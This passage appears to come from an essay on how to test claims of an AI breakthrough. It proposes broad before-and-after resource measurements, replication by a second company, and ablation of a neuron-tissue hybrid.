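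An insight of the kind claimed has to make many different problems easier. Testers could choose 50 problems from unrelated fields in advance and measure the resources needed to solve them before and after the supposed breakthrough. If 45 of them took fewer resources afterwards, that would be good evidence of a broad insight, while a reduction on only three would suggest a useful trick. The problems should include real work, because success on tests may not carry over. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths estimated from benchmarks with those that AI managed in actual work at an 80% success rate. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the figure from inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the figure from inside Google.

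Replication can show whether a claimed insight works in general or only in one company's model. A second company would train models with and without the idea, at several sizes and from different random starting weights. Suppose the original model became ten times as efficient. If the second company's models did too, the idea would explain the gain. If they gained only 10%, the rest of the original gain probably came from something else, such as better data or a bug the first company had fixed. Secrecy makes this test difficult, since a company with a valuable idea has a strong reason to keep it from competitors.

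Ablation is the main test of the tissue claim. Experimenters could replace the neurons with the same substitutes used for the hybrid that played Doom, but they should measure performance on AI research rather than on a game. If the hybrid designs better experiments with its neurons than with any substitute, and other laboratories find the same with fresh cultures, we should be much more confident in the tissue claim. If it does just as well when random spikes replace the neurons' activity, the breakthrough was in the software.
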